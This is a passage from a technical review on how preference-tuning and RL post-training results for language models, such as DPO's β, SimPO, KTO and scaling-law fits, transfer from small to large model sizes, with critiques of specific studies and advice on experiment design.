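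Small runs also save less compute when the dataset is fixed. When parameters and data grow together, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million. With a fixed set of preference comparisons, compute grows only about in proportion to size. A 70-billion-parameter DPO run then uses about as much compute as ten runs at 7 billion, and ten runs are far too few for a search as thorough as that of Lourie and colleagues.

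### Transferring a range instead of a single value

A developer may not need the exact optimum if many settings do almost as well. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, studied this for a different choice, how to divide a fixed number of training examples between supervised fine-tuning and a later stage of DPO or GRPO. They gave 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples to supervised fine-tuning, on four tasks and with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They called a division near-optimal if it scored within a chosen tolerance, such as 5%, of the best one.

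The near-optimal range transferred from small models to larger ones more reliably than the single best division did. In runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers used the midpoint of the small model's range for the larger model. The larger model scored within 5% of its best score in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%.

That success partly reflects how little the choice of division mattered. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the divisions that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks, so an even split chosen without any experiment might also have done well. The range generally widened with model size, but Wang and colleagues warn that this depends on how they defined the tolerance. For example, a 5% tolerance allows a loss of 2 points for a model that scores 40 and 4 points for a larger model that scores 80. The larger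 model therefore has a wider near-optimal range even if moving away from the best division lowers both scores by the same number of points.

The idea could apply to regularizers, but no experiment here tests it for β. A range of good values transfers between model sizes when it is wide compared with how far the best value moves. If any β within a factor of four of the best one works well, and the best β falls by a factor of three between two sizes, the old value is still acceptable. In the DPO study, the learning rate had no such margin at β = 0.01, where doubling it took the 4-billion-parameter model from the best score in the shared grid to nearly the worst.

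### A ranking that reverses at 7 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found a case where rankings of methods were no more stable across model sizes than settings. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with the same software and data, changing mainly the loss. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. KTO is a preference loss that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

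| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

The order of the four methods reverses completely from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. SimPO is the only one of the three preference losses that doesn't use a reference model, so the table seems to show that a reference model is valuable for small models and unnecessary for larger ones. Taken at face value, this would be some of the strongest evidence that the value of this regularizer shrinks with scale, but it has several weaknesses.

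The scores depend heavily on answer format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 62.9% of the problems correctly under lenient scoring, which accepts a correct answer anywhere in the response, but only 10.7% under strict scoring, which requires a set format. The scores in its column therefore mostly measure formatting. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its lenient one, while supervised fine-tuning lost 3.9 points to bad formatting. Under lenient scoring, the two methods would have about 80.9% and 80.3%, so nearly all of SimPO's 9.4-point lead comes from formatting.

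SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is only 2 points. With 1,319 problems, sampling error alone is about 1 point for each score. Variation between training runs could be larger, but the 7-billion-parameter experiments don't measure it, because a software fault made runs with different random seeds identical. Li fixed the fault but repeated only the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter experiments. In the repeated runs at 3 billion, DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points.

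Li also trained the largest model differently, using LoRA at 7 billion parameters but training all the weights in the smaller models. Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found similar scores, which is evidence that LoRA didn't cause the reversal. But this comparison relied on the scores that formatting had distorted, and Li didn't have the hardware to train all the weights at 7 billion.

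The reversal might not extend to other tasks either. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. The methods also ranked differently on MATH, where SimPO came second.

### The comparison with tuned settings

The most serious weakness is that Li used the same settings at every size, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a coefficient of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. That number means something different in each. If c is SimPO's coefficient and γ its target margin, the loss is

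loss = −log σ( c × (average log-probability per token of y⁺ − the same for y⁻) − γ )

The push to widen the gap falls to half its maximum when the gap reaches γ/c. With Li's values of c = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, that gap is 5 nats per token, so the average token of the preferred response is about 150 times as probable as that of the rejected one. Before the gap reached that size, almost nothing in SimPO's loss limited it. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics, the best value of c was 20, and the push fell to half at a gap of 0.8 nats per token for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

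When each method was tuned separately, SimPO did not overtake DPO on mathematics. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested both on GSM8K with Qwen 2.5. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 78.9% and DPO 83.0%; at 14 billion, they scored 85.9% and 87.3%. DPO also had the higher average over six mathematics tests at both sizes. These runs started from base models and used different training data from Li's, so they don't exactly repeat Li's experiment. SimPO could win on chat, as it did on Arena-Hard with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. So the evidence that larger models don't need the reference model is much weaker than Li's table suggests.

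### Twenty variants of DPO at one size

Li also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 preference losses, five times each. The losses included IPO, conservative DPO (which adds label smoothing) and a version that adapts β during training. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. Only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the 19 comparisons, to about 0.26%, because at 5% about one of the 19 would appear significant by chance.

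This doesn't show that the variants are equivalent. ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with a preference loss, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO on average, but the p-value was 1.3%, so five runs per method could miss a gain of that size. Some regularizers also had little opportunity to help in this test. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at problems with known answers, so they probably contained few wrong labels for label smoothing to correct.

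### Differences that small models don't show

A tie between methods at a small size may be as misleading as a ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO), which depend only on the gap between the scores of two responses, with four pointwise losses, which raise one score and lower the other separately. The two groups' chat results overlapped for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but the pairwise losses were clearly better for the 8-billion-parameter model. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, none gave a larger difference on any metric.

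On mathematics, the same difference was clear at 14 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. The researchers suggest that the choice of loss matters most when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. On an easy task, nearly every method succeeds. For example, all but one of the eight losses produced a win rate above 90% in summarizing Reddit posts at 3 billion parameters. On a task that is too hard, the model lacks the capacity to benefit from a better loss.

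If regularizers behave the same way, a regularizer that would help a larger model may show no benefit in a small one. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the small model easier tasks, so that it succeeds about as often as the large model does on the real tasks. None of the experiments covered here tested this approach.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

Curves have the best record of prediction, at least for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the share of held-out problems that a policy solves after C hours of GPU time as

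pass rate = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_half/C)^s )

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling that training approaches, C_half is the compute at which the policy has made half of the possible gain, and s is the steepness of the rise. The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the fitted curve closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a much larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

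The curve separates the speed of a method from its ceiling, which matters when a regularizer slows learning at first. Suppose a policy starts at 20%. Without a regularizer its ceiling is 50% and C_half is 1,000 hours. With one, the ceiling is 60% and C_half is 3,000 hours. With s = 1 and these invented values, the pass rates are:

| GPU-hours | Without regularizer | With regularizer |
|---|---|---|
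| 1,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 49% | 58% |

A developer who stops at 1,000 hours would reject the regularizer. Khatri and colleagues report that the ranking of real methods can also reverse with longer training. In their 8-billion-parameter experiments, GSPO's and CISPO's rules for handling large changes in token probabilities led to a higher ceiling than DAPO's clipping. Other choices, such as how to normalize rewards, mainly changed the speed of approaching the ceiling. None of their runs had a KL penalty, so the study doesn't show whether a penalty changes the ceiling, the speed or both.

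Estimating a ceiling requires a run long enough to approach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that developers with limited compute often cannot reach the plateau. Over the range of compute used for fitting, a simpler law that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute matched the results about as well as the law with a ceiling. Both laws predicted results reliably up to about twice that compute in mathematics, but less consistently in coding and planning.

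A curve that only rises also can't represent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' law can represent it, but the predicted peak is very sensitive to the decay coefficient, which is hard to estimate before the decline begins. Smooth curves can't predict a sudden collapse either. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some of the choices they tested became unstable beyond that point.

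### Predicting a larger model

Khatri and colleagues' law applies to one model at a time. The same amount of compute also has different effects on models of different sizes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that Khatri and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model matched their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did predict from one size to another. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong. For a model with N parameters and an amount X of compute or data, they found

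log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N), where k(N) = k_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The learning efficiency, k(N), grows with model size but levels off towards k_max, reaching half of that limit at size N₀. If k(N) is 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the errors by about 21%. A fit to only the models up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. The early steps of a run also predicted the rest of it. The same form of law fitted Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, although it had to be refitted.

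The 72-billion-parameter model is only 2.25 times as large as the next largest, far short of the fortyfold jump from the DPO experiments to the largest open models. The law also has a formula for k(N) but not for the starting level E(N), which is a separate number for each model size. An accurate prediction on the training task can also miss harm on other tasks. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles, which were not part of the training.

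Tan and colleagues varied the model, the data and the compute, but not β. To apply their approach to a regularizer, researchers would have to fit the law with and without the regularizer at several model sizes, then check whether the difference in k or E follows a trend that predicts the difference for the largest model.

Extrapolating a difference between two methods is riskier than extrapolating a single curve. Lourie and colleagues used small models to compare placing a transformer's normalization layers before or after each sublayer. Placing them before was better at the sizes they tested. At far larger sizes, the predicted winner depended on whether they assumed that both designs approach the same lowest possible loss. When they refit a single scaling law to different random samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out.

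### What a small experiment needs

To measure how a regularizer's benefit changes with scale, a researcher needs runs with and without it at every size, and has to tune the learning rate separately for each. Training without the regularizer may need a lower learning rate, and a shared rate would then exaggerate the benefit. If the best β or learning rate lies at the edge of the grid, the researcher should extend the grid before drawing a conclusion. The results should include the score at each setting, because the best score alone doesn't show how sensitive performance is to those settings.

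Smaller changes in a regularizer's benefit between model sizes take more runs to detect. Suppose scores vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, as DPO's did in Li's 3-billion-parameter experiments. With n runs in each of the four groups (small and large model, with and without the regularizer), the change in benefit has a standard error of 4/√n points. A change of 4 points reaches two standard errors with 4 runs per group, or 16 in total, while a change of 2 points requires 64 in total. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with the KL penalty, the benefit grew by 4.5 points between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. With the same variation between runs, a trend of that size would need several runs per group to be convincing.

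Comparing two model sizes can show a difference but not whether it continues at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues recommend using a few widely separated sizes and holding out the largest to test a prediction made from the others. For preference tuning, the models should come from one family and have the same kind of fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, researchers should enlarge the policy and the reward model in separate experiments, since the two can have opposite effects on the need for regularization. Response length and the staleness of samples should match the planned large run, particularly when testing trust regions.

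Researchers should record the KL divergence and the scale of the rewards for each run, so that they can trace a change in the best β to a cause. They should also measure quality several times during training, because comparing only final checkpoints does not distinguish a regularizer that improves the best result from one that only delays the decline. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward, and scoring answers both strictly and leniently would show whether a method has improved the answers or only their format.

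Even well-designed small experiments are best used to choose candidates for short runs at the target size. In the Dolci experiments, the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end, while the setting copied from the 1.7-billion-parameter model was nearly the worst. Mahadik and colleagues report that a full run at 14 billion parameters took about 165 GPU-hours. At that rate, running nine settings for 30% of training and finishing only the best one would take about 560 GPU-hours, compared with almost 1,500 for nine full runs.

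The correlation was lowest, at 0.63, for the largest model, so continuing several candidates is safer than continuing only the leader. Weak penalties also have an advantage in short runs, because the damage from too little restraint may appear only later. At least one candidate with a stronger penalty should therefore run to the end, even if it is behind at first.
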